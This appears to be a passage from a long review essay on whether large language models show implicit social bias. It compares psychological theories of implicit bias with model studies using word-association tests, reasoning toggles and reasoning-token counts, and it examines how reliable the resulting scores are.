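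Schwitzgebel's approach to the professor seems to suit this pattern. Calling a model "explicitly unbiased but implicitly biased" suggests that the word lists reveal its real attitude and the polite answers hide it. Listing what the model does in each situation avoids that suggestion and is more informative. It is also unclear whether the trait would belong to the model or to a persona it adopts. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier findings that assigning a model a persona with a particular social identity changes its responses in stereotypical ways. A bias that appears under one persona and disappears under another is weak evidence of a trait of the model as a whole.

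### Something people do

De Houwer's *Implicit Bias is Behavior* (2019) proposed dropping the hidden attitude altogether, partly for a practical reason. If researchers treat a test as a measure of something hidden in the mind, and the test fails to predict behaviour, they cannot easily tell whether the test is poor or their theory of the hidden thing is wrong.

De Houwer defines implicit bias as behaviour that is implicitly influenced by cues about a person's social group. The influence counts as implicit if it is quick, effortless, unintentional, unconscious or hard to control, and he notes that these features do not always go together. On this definition, a slower response on the IAT is itself a case of implicit bias, and so is an unintended frown at a stranger because of his skin colour. He compares the IAT to a driving simulator, which predicts driving on the road to the extent that the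 conditions are alike. Nobody needs to assume that the simulator measures a hidden driving essence.

Half of this definition is easy to apply to a model. A researcher can change "Julia" to "Ben", keep the rest of the prompt the same, and see whether the output changes. The researcher also has to show that the group caused the change. De Houwer makes this point about the IAT, where the familiarity of the faces might affect responses instead of their skin colour. The colour words "black" and "white" create the same problem in the LLM Word Association Test.

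The other half of the definition, that the response be automatic, is harder to apply to a model. Researchers make people respond automatically by, for instance, setting a deadline, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for models. De Houwer's theory therefore supports calling GPT-4's workshop decisions biased, but calling them implicitly biased requires another argument. The theory does not support the claim by Bai and colleagues that models "harbor" implicit biases, because it holds that a bias is not something anyone can harbor.

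De Houwer also separates whether behaviour is biased from whether it is wrong. This distinction is useful for studying models, because researchers can agree that a name changed the output while disagreeing about whether it should have.

### The bias of crowds

Some IAT results are puzzling if the test measures something lasting in each person. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, point out that average bias is widespread and robust, while individual scores are unstable over a few weeks. Young children also show about as much implicit bias as adults, which suggests that people learn their biases early. But if people kept those biases into adulthood, we would expect their scores to be more stable.

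Prediction raises further puzzles. Slides from the National Academies list studies in which individuals' scores correlate only weakly with behaviour. They also list studies that compare places, such as those on police shootings across metropolitan areas or on gender bias and performance in science across countries.

Payne and his colleagues propose that the test measures accessibility, or how readily a concept comes to mind. Accessibility varies between people and between situations. Someone may score differently after a morning reading crime reports than after a morning at a wedding. Each person's score reflects passing and partial associations, but these fluctuations cancel out in a large group's average, which then reflects the bias in the surroundings. They call this the "bias of crowds", after the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's poor guesses can average out to a good one.

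Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, use real and simulated data to argue that measurement error explains the same puzzles. Suppose that people's lasting levels of bias vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each test adds random error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between people's scores on two occasions would be only about 0.5. If we average the scores of 1,000 people in each of many towns, the error in each average shrinks to about 0.01. Even if the towns differ by a standard deviation of only 0.05, their averages will correlate at about 0.97 when everyone takes the test again. Individual scores would therefore look much less stable than town averages, even though each person's level of bias is fixed.

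Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) reply in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that a biased test result may reflect a biased person or a biased environment, and that "It could be both." Both views predict stable averages, so finding them cannot show which view is right. Testing the same people many times would be more informative. If people in similar surroundings still differed consistently once the noise had averaged out, that would favour Connor and Evers.

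Language models fit this theory fairly well. The obvious counterpart of accessibility is the probability of a word in a given context. Training has a lasting effect on this probability, while the prompt changes it temporarily. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* gives a similar account of people, who learn without trying which things tend to occur together. On this account, if people often encounter a group alongside a stereotyped trait, the two will come to mind together, whatever those people believe. Researchers could test the parallel by training otherwise identical models on text from different places or periods and checking whether their bias scores vary with the text.

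But even under this theory, GPT-4 resembles a town's average IAT score more than an individual participant, because training has already combined the writing of a huge number of people. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes noise, but it does not average across individuals, since there are no separate GPT-4s with different histories.

### What language statistics track

If people absorb implicit biases from their surroundings, written language might contain traces of those biases. But it is also reasonable to guess that text reflects people's explicit attitudes instead, because, as Morehouse and colleagues observe, people consciously decide what to say. Until recently, researchers had mostly assumed one or the other without testing it.

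Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, compared English speakers' attitudes to a range of topics with how word embeddings represent those topics. Embeddings from contemporary English were strongly related to implicitly measured attitudes but not to explicitly measured ones. The relationship with implicit measures also held across 200 years of English books and in most of the 53 other languages in the study.

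Bhatia and Walasek (2023) provide independent support. They predicted implicit attitudes by combining representations from language with word ratings that other researchers had collected from people. Their method predicted implicit attitudes better than people's explicit attitudes did, and much of the variation it predicted was not explained by explicit attitudes.

These findings favour theories in which implicit bias comes from repeated exposure to patterns in people's surroundings, including the bias of crowds and the associative theories of Fazio and of Gawronski and Bodenhausen. The historical result suggests that the source of the bias changes slowly, since few of today's participants can have read much from the early nineteenth century. Connor and Evers can still accept all of this, because people could absorb a bias from their surroundings and then keep it. The findings also leave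 open Greenwald and Banaji's question about awareness, since people may know which associations they have learned from their culture. Influence can also run the other way, from people's attitudes to what they write.

The results help explain why a program that learns from text can reproduce the usual pattern of IAT scores, but they do not show that the program's associations are implicit. Word associations in an archive of old newspapers might correlate just as closely with its readers' implicit attitudes, but that would not show that the archive had implicit attitudes. The results also may not apply to GPT-4, because Charlesworth and Cunningham studied word embeddings, and GPT-4's post-training may have changed some of the associations.

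### Bias without a stored stereotype

Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that a program and a person can share a bias even if neither has stored a prejudiced belief. She starts with a program that classifies objects as skis or snowboards. The programmer gives it the length and width of many objects, each with the correct label. To classify a new object, the program finds the five labeled objects closest to it in length and width and picks the most common label among them. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the new object a snowboard.

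Johnson then replaces the objects with people, the measurements with age, and the labels with "good with computers" and "bad with computers". If most of the older people in the data are labeled "bad with computers", the program will give the next older person the same label. No line of code contains the rule that older people are bad with computers, but the program behaves as if one did. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

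The data could be skewed because the programmer collected it at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching elderly visitors to use social media, or because the person labelling it was prejudiced. It could also be accurate, because older people in that society do have more trouble with computers, perhaps as a result of discrimination. The program works the same way in all these cases.

Johnson thinks people can work like this too. She imagines a colleague who helps an elderly woman called Jan join a video call. Asked why, he says elderly people are bad with computers. A second colleague also assumes that Jan needs help, but believes elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else and cannot explain her assumption. She might have an unconscious belief about the elderly, or she might just be comparing Jan with people she has met before, as the program does, and have no stored stereotype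 to discover. A third colleague might judge Jan by her trust in Fox News, whose viewers tend to be old, without thinking about age at all.

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) develops this into a general theory. Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, and a bias is whatever systematically leads a system to favour one of them. One such bias is human vision's assumption that light comes from above, which it uses to work out from shading whether a surface bulges or sinks. Social biases similarly lead from a person's group to a stereotypical conclusion about them. A professor who has written books arguing that women can't do mathematics, an egalitarian professor who just finds Mary "less suitable" for a mathematics course, and a program trained on past students' careers can all have the same bias, because they all go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she should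 not get a place.

A critic could object that nearly every classifier is biased in Johnson's sense, including the ski program and a spam filter. Johnson accepts this. She writes that bias exists wherever induction does, meaning wherever a system draws general conclusions from limited evidence, and she does not use the word as a criticism. But then calling GPT-4 biased means little more than that it learned from data.

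Restricting the theory to social bias excludes the ski example, whose labels have nothing to do with social groups. The restricted theory may still include a program that uses age to estimate the risk of a heart attack, which most people would not call prejudiced. The philosopher Thomas Kelly narrows the concept differently, defining bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as believing what the evidence supports or treating people with respect. On this definition, an accurate ski program is unbiased, and an admissions program that ignores Mary's excellent grades is biased. Johnson replies that some systematic errors, such as always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle", are not biases, and that some biases, like the one in vision, are useful.

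Kelly's definition is also hard to apply to the word test. An employer who prefers Ben to an equally qualified Julia violates a familiar norm of fairness. It is less clear which norm a model violates by writing "Ben" after "management" when the instructions permit either name.

The objection limits what Johnson's account implies about language models, but it does not refute her central claim that bias does not require a stored prejudiced belief. If GPT-4 and a person draw the same conclusion from someone's social group, they share a bias in Johnson's sense, but they may not share the other properties that psychologists attribute to implicit bias, such as being hard to control. Johnson warns that different processes can produce similar outputs. The difference matters for correcting a bias, since she suggests that argument may correct one in someone's reasoning, while one in perception may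 need exposure to counterexamples.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4's biases are "truly implicit". A language model is far more complicated than Johnson's voting program, and may have learned to represent a stereotype. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out, because the model could produce the same word lists whether or not it represents one.

### Do models have two kinds of bias?

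Even if a model can have a bias, dividing its biases into implicit and explicit ones may not be useful. Morehouse and colleagues report that researchers use "explicit" for different things in models. Some ask a model whether statements such as "women are nurses as men are surgeons" are correct, while others count direct mentions of gender-related phrases or stereotypes. Morehouse and colleagues accept the distinction for people, where statistical analyses suggest that the two kinds of bias are related but separate, but they doubt that it is useful for models.

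Morehouse and colleagues' doubts are partly about whose beliefs the tests measure. They cite growing evidence that people's implicit associations reflect beliefs aggregated across a society, while explicit ones reflect the individual's own beliefs. Average IAT scores for counties or states often predict important outcomes better than individual scores do. They argue that the contrast between societal and individual beliefs makes no sense for a language model, because it learns from the combined text of an enormous number of people.

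This objection assumes something close to the bias of crowds, so anyone who agrees with Connor and Evers can reject its premise. The fairly small group of developers and raters who decide which answers to reward in post-training can't stand in for the individual, because contrasting them with the writers of the training text would compare two groups of people, and neither group's beliefs are the model's own. The objection therefore seems right that a model may have a counterpart to a society's shared associations but has no obvious counterpart to the personal convictions that people hold alongside them.

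Morehouse and colleagues also question whether models control some answers less than others. Psychologists expect implicit bias to affect even people who report no explicit bias, because it is harder to control. A model's training data and later tuning affect its answers to tests of both explicit and implicit bias. If post-training covered sexist statements but not word lists, the gap between GPT-4's answers to the two would reflect what the developers trained, and they might have removed the bias from its word-list answers just as easily if they had tried.

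This objection rests on missing evidence, which experiments could supply. Researchers could put equal effort into training a model to be even-handed on direct and indirect tests, then see whether its indirect answers remain harder to change. Morehouse and colleagues leave this to future research. In the meantime, they recommend keeping the distinction between direct and indirect tests, which applies to both people and models.

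| Theory of implicit bias | What it requires | Could a model meet it? | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unconscious trace | Past experience affects a judgment, and introspection misses or misidentifies the influence | Training leaves traces, but it is unsettled whether a model has the introspection this requires | The model accurately reports other influences from its own processing but misses the effect of a person's group |
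| An automatic association | A learned link triggers a response regardless of the person's aims, and another process can check it | A model has associations in a loose sense; whether it has two such processes is an open question | The same question gets a more stereotyped answer when the model has less opportunity to check it |
| A trait | A broad, lasting tendency to act in certain ways and, on some versions, to feel in certain ways | Yes for behaviour, if the tendency is broad enough; unknown for feelings | The same tilt appears across very different tasks, wordings and personas |
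| A kind of behaviour | Cues about a social group influence behaviour under automatic conditions | Yes for the influence of the cues; the automatic conditions have no agreed equivalent | Changing only the group changes the output, under conditions that researchers can justify calling automatic |
| The bias of crowds | Surroundings affect how readily concepts come to mind, and group averages reveal this | Largely, though a model resembles the average more than it resembles a person | Scores change with the training text and with the context in the prompt |
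| Johnson's functional account | A system moves from someone's group to a stereotypical conclusion that the evidence leaves open | Yes, as can much simpler programs | The output follows the stereotype when the evidence is inconclusive; for a "truly implicit" bias, researchers also find no stored stereotype in the network |

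## Does a language model have automatic responses that deliberation can override?

Theories that treat implicit bias as automatic depend on a distinction between quick and considered responses. Researchers need to know what makes a response automatic before they can look for the same distinction in a language model.

In 1994, the psychologist John Bargh distinguished four features of automatic responses. A response is unintended if the person did not set out to make it, uncontrolled if they cannot easily stop it, efficient if it takes little attention, and outside awareness if they do not notice it or do not know what caused it.

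Researchers have proposed counterparts in language models to two of these marks, control and efficiency. To study control, they turn a model's reasoning mode off and on and treat the answer without reasoning as the automatic one. They also ask models to follow a rule that conflicts with a stereotype and count the mistakes. To study efficiency, they count the tokens a model generates before it answers. These tests do not cover intention or awareness, which are harder to apply to a model.

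### How people take the word test

The LLM Word Association Test sets no deadline, so it might not capture automatic responses even in people. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave a version of it to forty Dutch speakers. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento, and many people associate it with migrants and their families. Participants matched each of six Straattaal words, such as "doekoe" (money), and their standard Dutch equivalents with one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. They sorted every word according to the stereotype in 100 of the 160 completed tests, and their average score was 0.84.

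Oldenhof and colleagues think that participants noticed the two kinds of words and applied one rule to the whole list, which is a deliberate strategy. The scores alone don't prove this, because twelve quick associations could produce the same scores. But people can evidently get a very high score without time pressure, so a model's high score is not evidence of an automatic response.

The researchers also compared indirect scores with direct ratings of how strongly Straattaal suggests a migration background. Among 83 people who took an actual IAT, the correlation was only 0.19. Across seven models, each with three sets of instructions, word-test scores and ratings correlated at 0.58. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that people have separate automatic and controlled processes and models do not. Two simpler explanations are that a model that has learned less about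 Straattaal would tend to score low on both tests, and that instructions to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered both scores.

### Turning reasoning on

Molly Apsel and Michael Jones tested whether reasoning lowers scores on the word test in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 15 stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, and ran the test 50 times for each stereotype, with and without reasoning, on four families of models. A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype:

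| Models | Method of adding reasoning | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Switching to a different model | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Built-in setting | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Built-in setting | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction in the prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares a single model with a setting on and off, and the fall is large. For GPT, Apsel and Jones compared GPT-4.1 with o3, so other differences between the two models could explain the change. The Llama result provides little evidence about reasoning. Llama's prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but also one to include no additional text. If Llama followed the second instruction, it never wrote out any reasoning. Its scores on several stereotypes were identical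 to three decimal places.

With reasoning on, the scores for some stereotypes changed much more than others. Claude's score for careers and family fell from 0.995 to 0.028, meaning it divided the words almost evenly. Its score for skin tone stayed at 0.998, which Apsel and Jones suggest is perhaps because "light" and "dark" have many ordinary meanings unrelated to people. Gemini's average barely changed, but its score for age fell from 0.868 to 0.104, while the average of its other 14 scores rose slightly.

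An average can also fall because some scores drop below zero. With reasoning on, Claude's score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, a much stronger tendency to put the positive words with "fat" and the negative ones with "thin". This lowers the average but moves the model further from an even split. Claude's average distance from zero fell by about half, from 0.61 to 0.32, whereas the published averages, which keep the signs, fell by more than two-thirds.

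Reasoning changed Claude's output, but it may not have overridden an automatic response. Apsel and Jones say the model may start on a stereotyped answer and then suppress it, or the values it learned in training may guide the answer from the start. Only suppression would be an override, and they did not analyze the reasoning text to see which happened.

### Word associations with no social content

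Apsel and Jones began with a more general theory about pattern learning. After seeing strings of letters that follow a made-up grammar, people can usually recognize new strings that fit it, but they do worse if they have to put their reasoning into words. Ryan Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect in language models. If implicit bias comes from the same kind of learning, reasoning should weaken it, whatever the associations are about.

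One study tested this with words like "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" often appears near bad things, such as damage and illness, and "restore" near good ones, such as peace and health. On indirect tests, people respond to such words as if they were good or bad. In the study, models matched clearly positive and negative words, such as "joy" and "nightmares", with either a word like "cause" or a word like "restore". Without reasoning, the models tended to match the positive words with words like "restore". Turning reasoning on did not significantly change this tendency for any family of models, and the GPT and Claude scores for it, if anything, rose slightly.

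This counts against a general split between automatic and deliberate answers. When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of words about equally. If reasoning replaced learned associations with the judgments a model gives when asked directly, it should have weakened these associations too. A better explanation may be that developers trained the models to avoid social stereotypes, and that reasoning gives this training more influence on the answer. Developers had no reason to train the models to be even-handed about "cause" and "restore", so reasoning would leave those associations alone.

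However, people who deliberate correct only the associations they have some reason to reject, and few people would object to pairing "cause" with "nightmares". Someone with plenty of time might make the same pairings as the models. Apsel and Jones did not give this task to people, so it is unclear how deliberation should affect the score. They also used only eight of these words, too few for the direct ratings to detect anything but a large difference. For Claude, the difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.069; the usual threshold is 0.05).

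### Does more reasoning mean less bias?

If reasoning works like deliberation, more of it should reduce bias further. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on six decision-making biases that don't involve social groups. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Kraishan gave seven models 30 scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version meant to trigger a bias, and varied the requested limit on reasoning up to 8,192 tokens.

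More reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. But anchoring was the only bias the models showed in the same direction as people, so most scenarios had no human-like bias for reasoning to override. Extra reasoning did not lower anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but an instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt did. Five scenarios are too few to be confident about the instruction's effect.

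Kraishan also found that the requested limit poorly predicted how much a model reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,188 tokens even when the limit was zero. Researchers who compare models with reasoning on and off therefore need to check how much the models reasoned in each condition.

Results from some newer models better support the analogy with deliberation. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on images in which one element breaks a repeated pattern, and measured how often they answered as if the pattern continued. An intermediate level of reasoning cut this rate from 93.2% to about 40% for ChatGPT-5.3. But the reasoning text of other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, often described the odd element correctly and then rejected the observation in favour of the pattern. Psychologists usually expect deliberation to correct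 a habitual response, but in these cases the models settled on the habitual response while deliberating. This is less surprising given that the same network generates both the reasoning and the answer, one token at a time.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked for quick and deliberate thinking in how people and models organize knowledge. They built networks from about 12,000 words. One network, a stand-in for quick thinking, linked words that people or models freely associate, such as "doctor" and "hospital". Others, stand-ins for deliberate thinking, linked words through definitions and categories. In the human data, the definition and category networks contained less gender bias than the association network. In data from two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the relationship between network type and bias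 was inconsistent.

This could mean that models lack a kind of knowledge that helps people regulate bias, as Abramski and colleagues propose. But the human free associations came from thousands of participants, while the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database that specialists compiled. The human result may therefore partly reflect a difference between ordinary people and reference works.

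### Counting tokens instead of milliseconds

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used the number of reasoning tokens in place of the IAT's response times. They gave each model lists of words for two groups and two topics, followed by a rule such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and asked it to sort a name such as Steve. The other condition reversed the rule, linking men with family and women with careers. Either rule determines the answer, so extra reasoning under the reversed rule might reflect the effort of going against an association.

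Lee and Lai ran ten of these tests on five reasoning models, with 20 wordings of the sorting instruction. Four of the models used more tokens under the reversed rule in most tests, and o3-mini used 53% more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed this pattern for flowers and insects but did the opposite for gender and race:

| Average tokens per answer | o3-mini, usual rule | o3-mini, reversed rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usual rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reversed rule |
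|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 64 | 126 | 232 | 253 |
| Men and women, career and family | 70 | 99 | 280 | 213 |
| White and Black names (first set), pleasant and unpleasant | 330 | 522 | 386 | 339 |

Some evidence suggests that the token counts reflect effort. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found that models wrote longer reasoning for more complex logical rules, such as one that holds when exactly one of two conditions is true. The flowers and insects test also supports this. All five models used more tokens when the rule linked insects with pleasant words, and a developer has no obvious reason to make a model cautious about insects.

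Caution probably explains some of the other results. o3-mini used about five times as many tokens under the usual rule for race as under the usual rule for flowers and insects, although neither rule is hard to follow. The race rule links White names with pleasant words and Black names with unpleasant ones, and safety training might cover instructions like that. Lee and Lai suggest that such training also produced Claude's reversed results. If Claude's token counts measured effort alone, they would imply that it associates women with careers and men with family. That would be odd, because Claude Opus 4.1 showed a strong association in the opposite direction on the word test.

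Claude's reasoning texts are inconclusive. Bias was a common topic, and about 16% of the texts mentioned the IAT by name. But these mentions were nearly three times as common under the reversed rules, where Claude used fewer tokens on gender and race, so mentioning the test doesn't explain the longer reasoning.

Some of the extra tokens may be verbosity. A model can reach the right answer in its first sentence and keep checking it, and a strange rule gives it more to check. When Lee and Lai statistically grouped the words in the reasoning texts, the largest group included "sure", "check" and "mix", which sounds like double-checking, though they do not interpret it. OpenAI reports o3-mini's token counts only in multiples of 64. The gap for gender and careers is 29 tokens, less than half that increment, so the reported count may have been the same under both rules on many trials.

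Lee and Lai acknowledge that their prompts, unlike the IAT, do not push models to answer quickly. A longer reasoning text therefore does not show that a model needed the extra tokens. They propose repeating the test with a much lower token limit. They say the test measures only efficiency, and they leave unconscious, unintentional and uncontrolled processes to future work.

### Errors under a conflicting rule

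Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, counted mistakes instead. On each trial, the model sees a word and two pairs of categories, and must choose the pair that contains the word's category. If the word is "salary" and the pairs are "male + family" and "female + career", the correct answer is "female + career", because "salary" is a career word. If the model chooses "male + family", it has broken the sorting rule, perhaps because it associates salaries with men.

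A task with only one correct answer follows the logic of the IAT more closely than free word pairing does. If stereotypes still cause mistakes, the association is strong enough to disrupt the task, which is roughly what a lack of control would look like.

Cohen and Kincaid define interference as the proportion of correct answers when the pairs match the stereotype minus the proportion when they conflict with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, they estimate interference of 0.086 on gender and careers and 0.020 on gender and science. The figures are 0.017 and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.004 and 0.001 for GPT-5.

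Cohen and Kincaid analyzed refusals and incorrectly formatted answers separately from mistakes. Otherwise, a model that refused more often when the pairings conflicted with the stereotype would seem to show interference even if it sorted every word correctly. This is a realistic concern because 85% of o3-mini's refusals in Lee and Lai's tests came under the reversed rules. In Cohen and Kincaid's experiment, the estimated chance of a valid answer was above 98% for every model and subject, and refusals were about equally common under both kinds of pairings.

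The sample is very small, with 960 trials in total, or 80 for each combination of model, subject and type of pairing. The models did each trial only once. Interference of 0.086 amounts to about seven extra mistakes in 80 trials. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value according to the analysis, runs from 0.026 to 0.173, or about two to fourteen extra mistakes. For GPT-5, the estimate amounts to about a third of one mistake. Cohen and Kincaid also did not test how much the results depended on the wording of the prompt.

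GPT-5 may have the association despite its low score, because the task may be too easy to reveal it. A person with unlimited time would make very few mistakes on the IAT, since almost anyone can work out the correct key, but might still have the associations that the timed test detects. Cohen and Kincaid similarly warn against treating a lack of detectable interference as proof of neutrality.

The experiment also doesn't show whether reasoning prevents interference. Cohen and Kincaid left every model on its default settings, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. The evidence is also somewhat dated, because the newest models tested with an IAT-style test appear to be GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. A more direct test would give a current model the same conflicting rules with reasoning off and on. If the model made mistakes with reasoning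 off, and reasoning removed them for flowers and insects as well as for men and women, that would be much better evidence of an automatic response that deliberation can override.

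## Are the scores reliable?

It is unclear whether Claude Sonnet 4 would again make about seven extra mistakes if Cohen and Kincaid repeated their experiment, or whether a model's score on the LLM Word Association Test would be similar if the test were repeated. We need to know this before asking what the scores mean.

### How repeatable is the human test?

Psychologists check the IAT's reliability in two ways. Internal consistency is how closely different parts of a single sitting agree. Greenwald and colleagues cite an average of .80 across 257 studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, and it averages .50 across 58 studies. So the IAT measures something that is fairly consistent within one sitting but only partly persists to the next. The length of the gap seems to matter little, since the correlations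 over the longest intervals were similar to those within two days.

An internal consistency of .80 lets a researcher say with some confidence how a person responded that day. A retest correlation of .50 is high enough for comparing groups, because errors in individual scores mostly cancel out, but too low for labeling a person. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who lands in the more biased half of participants has only a two-in-three chance of landing there next time. Greenwald and colleagues recommend giving the IAT several times and averaging the scores, as researchers do with blood pressure readings. In one dataset, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of .89. At that reliability, the chance of landing in the more biased half again rises to about 85%.

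### What counts as testing a model again?

When a person retakes the IAT, the same person takes the same test on a different day, but a researcher who retests GPT-4 has to decide what to change.

The simplest way to retest a model is to send the same prompt again. The response can differ only because the software picks tokens at random, and researchers can turn most of this randomness off. The model then gives almost exactly the same response each time, so researchers learn very little about the test from a near-perfect retest correlation.

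Models answer questionnaires fairly consistently, even when their answers are sampled randomly. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. A program could then identify which model had produced a set of answers 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. When the program learned from answers in one language and was tested on the other, its best results were 78% and 73%. So the models were not answering at random, although this doesn't show what the questionnaires measured.

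Rewording the prompt is a harder test of reliability. When Shao and colleagues gave the models a second set of instructions with the same meaning, GPT-5.4's scores barely changed, while those of some other models changed more. Scores for social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between social groups, were comparatively stable. But the researchers used the original instructions in April 2026 and the new ones in late June, and they acknowledge that the companies may have changed the models in between.

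Some older models were far more sensitive. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a political quiz in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. Other researchers had used the quiz to place models on a political map, usually with an instruction that forced the model to pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and tested ten models. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. Even the model that gave valid answers most often, an early version of Mistral, failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid responses, the model said it could not express an opinion.

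Restoring the instruction did not make the results stable. Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings of the question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Changing the wording moved each model on the map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers had the models write something longer, such as a blog post, each model switched from its usual agreement to disagreement on about a third of the statements, and never the reverse. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings, so a rough description of their answers to the quiz would not have changed.

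Developers have since replaced those models, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might be more stable. *EconEvals* (2025) offers some support for this. It measured how patient models were about money, using 36 slightly different prompts. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, while the choice of prompt explained about 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. But small changes to a prompt are an easier test of stability than switching from a quiz to a blog post. A version of the word test that allowed "neither" would show how much its scores depend on forcing a choice.

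Translating the test can change the scores. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) used software to translate the word test into Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, and ran it on GPT-4 50 times per stereotype. In all five languages, including English, scores were above 0.75 for age and above 0.4 for race. But the French scores for gender and religion were below 0.1, while the English scores were high in every category.

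The choice of language could therefore change the main conclusion about GPT-4. In English, Liang and Mahmoud found little explicit bias and a lot of implicit bias, much as Bai and colleagues did. In French, GPT-4 scored 0.16 on ambiguous gender questions in the BBQ benchmark, where 0 also means no bias. That is higher than its French word-test score for gender, so a researcher working only in French might have found no hidden gender bias.

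Some of these differences may come from the translation. Liang and Mahmoud warn that the software can choose the wrong sense of a word, and they tested only one model. But stereotypes that scored high in one language mostly scored high in the others too. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) also used a word test in more than one language, and most scores linked "transgender" with negative words whatever the language. Translation seems to affect the size of a score more than its direction.

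Testing a later version of a model raises a different problem, because a change in the score may reflect a real change in the model. Oldenhof and colleagues found that newer and larger models associated Straattaal more strongly with people from a migration background. That difference may be real, and if so, a test that gave all the models the same score would be worse. Psychologists can reduce this problem by retesting people after a day or two, before their attitudes have much time to change. A researcher who uses a company's model over the internet may not know whether the model has changed between tests.

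### Why are thousands of prompts not thousands of participants?

Bai and colleagues ran a significance test on their 33,600 word-test scores and got a t statistic of 76.39. This is the average score divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary by chance. Values above about 2 usually count as significant, so 76 looks like very strong evidence.

But the calculation treats the 33,600 prompts as independent observations, even though they went to only eight models. If a psychologist asked eight people 4,200 questions each, she would learn a great deal about them, but her sample size would still be eight. Asking another thousand questions would tell her almost nothing about a ninth person.

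The finding that models lean towards stereotypes would probably hold up under a fairer test. In the first of the four large runs, the overall average was 0.24. If the averages of all eight models lay between the smallest Llama model's 0.03 and Claude 3 Opus's 0.41, a test that treated each model as one observation would give a t of at least 3.3, however the averages were spread within that range. The threshold for eight observations is about 2.4. That is decent evidence, but much weaker than 76 suggests. Eight may also overstate the number of independent observations, because the models belong to only three families, and related models may share training text and methods.

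Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) still counted each prompt as an observation in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. They wrote medical versions of the word test, sent 12,000 prompts to ten models, and reported a t-statistic of 57.72. Six of the ten models were different sizes of Qwen3, and two more came from DeepSeek. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used questionnaires on sexism and racism and instead treated each model as one individual.

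Prompts can be a reasonable sample for testing whether GPT-4 leans towards stereotypes on average, across prompts like the ones used. A significant result would apply only to GPT-4, though. The prompts also aren't fully independent, since they came in groups of 50 that shared a stereotype and a set of instructions.

### How much of a score comes from the prompt?

Reliability can be calculated by comparing how much models differ from each other with how much one model's score changes from prompt to prompt:

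reliability = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts)

In an invented example, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.02 between models and 0.06 between prompts. With one prompt per model, the reliability is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25, so three-quarters of the variation in scores comes from the prompts. Averaging twelve prompts per model divides the prompt variance by twelve, which raises the reliability to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.80, and averaging fifty raises it to 0.94.

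The same formula works for people, with occasions in place of prompts. If one IAT has a reliability of .50, the formula predicts .89 for the average of eight, matching the figure Greenwald and colleagues report.

Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word-test scores with a measure of bias based on word vectors. The correlation was .36 across individual prompts but .72 when they averaged over the prompts in each category, as we would expect if averaging removed noise. However, this correlation is across categories within one model, so it doesn't show whether the test can reliably rank one model above another.

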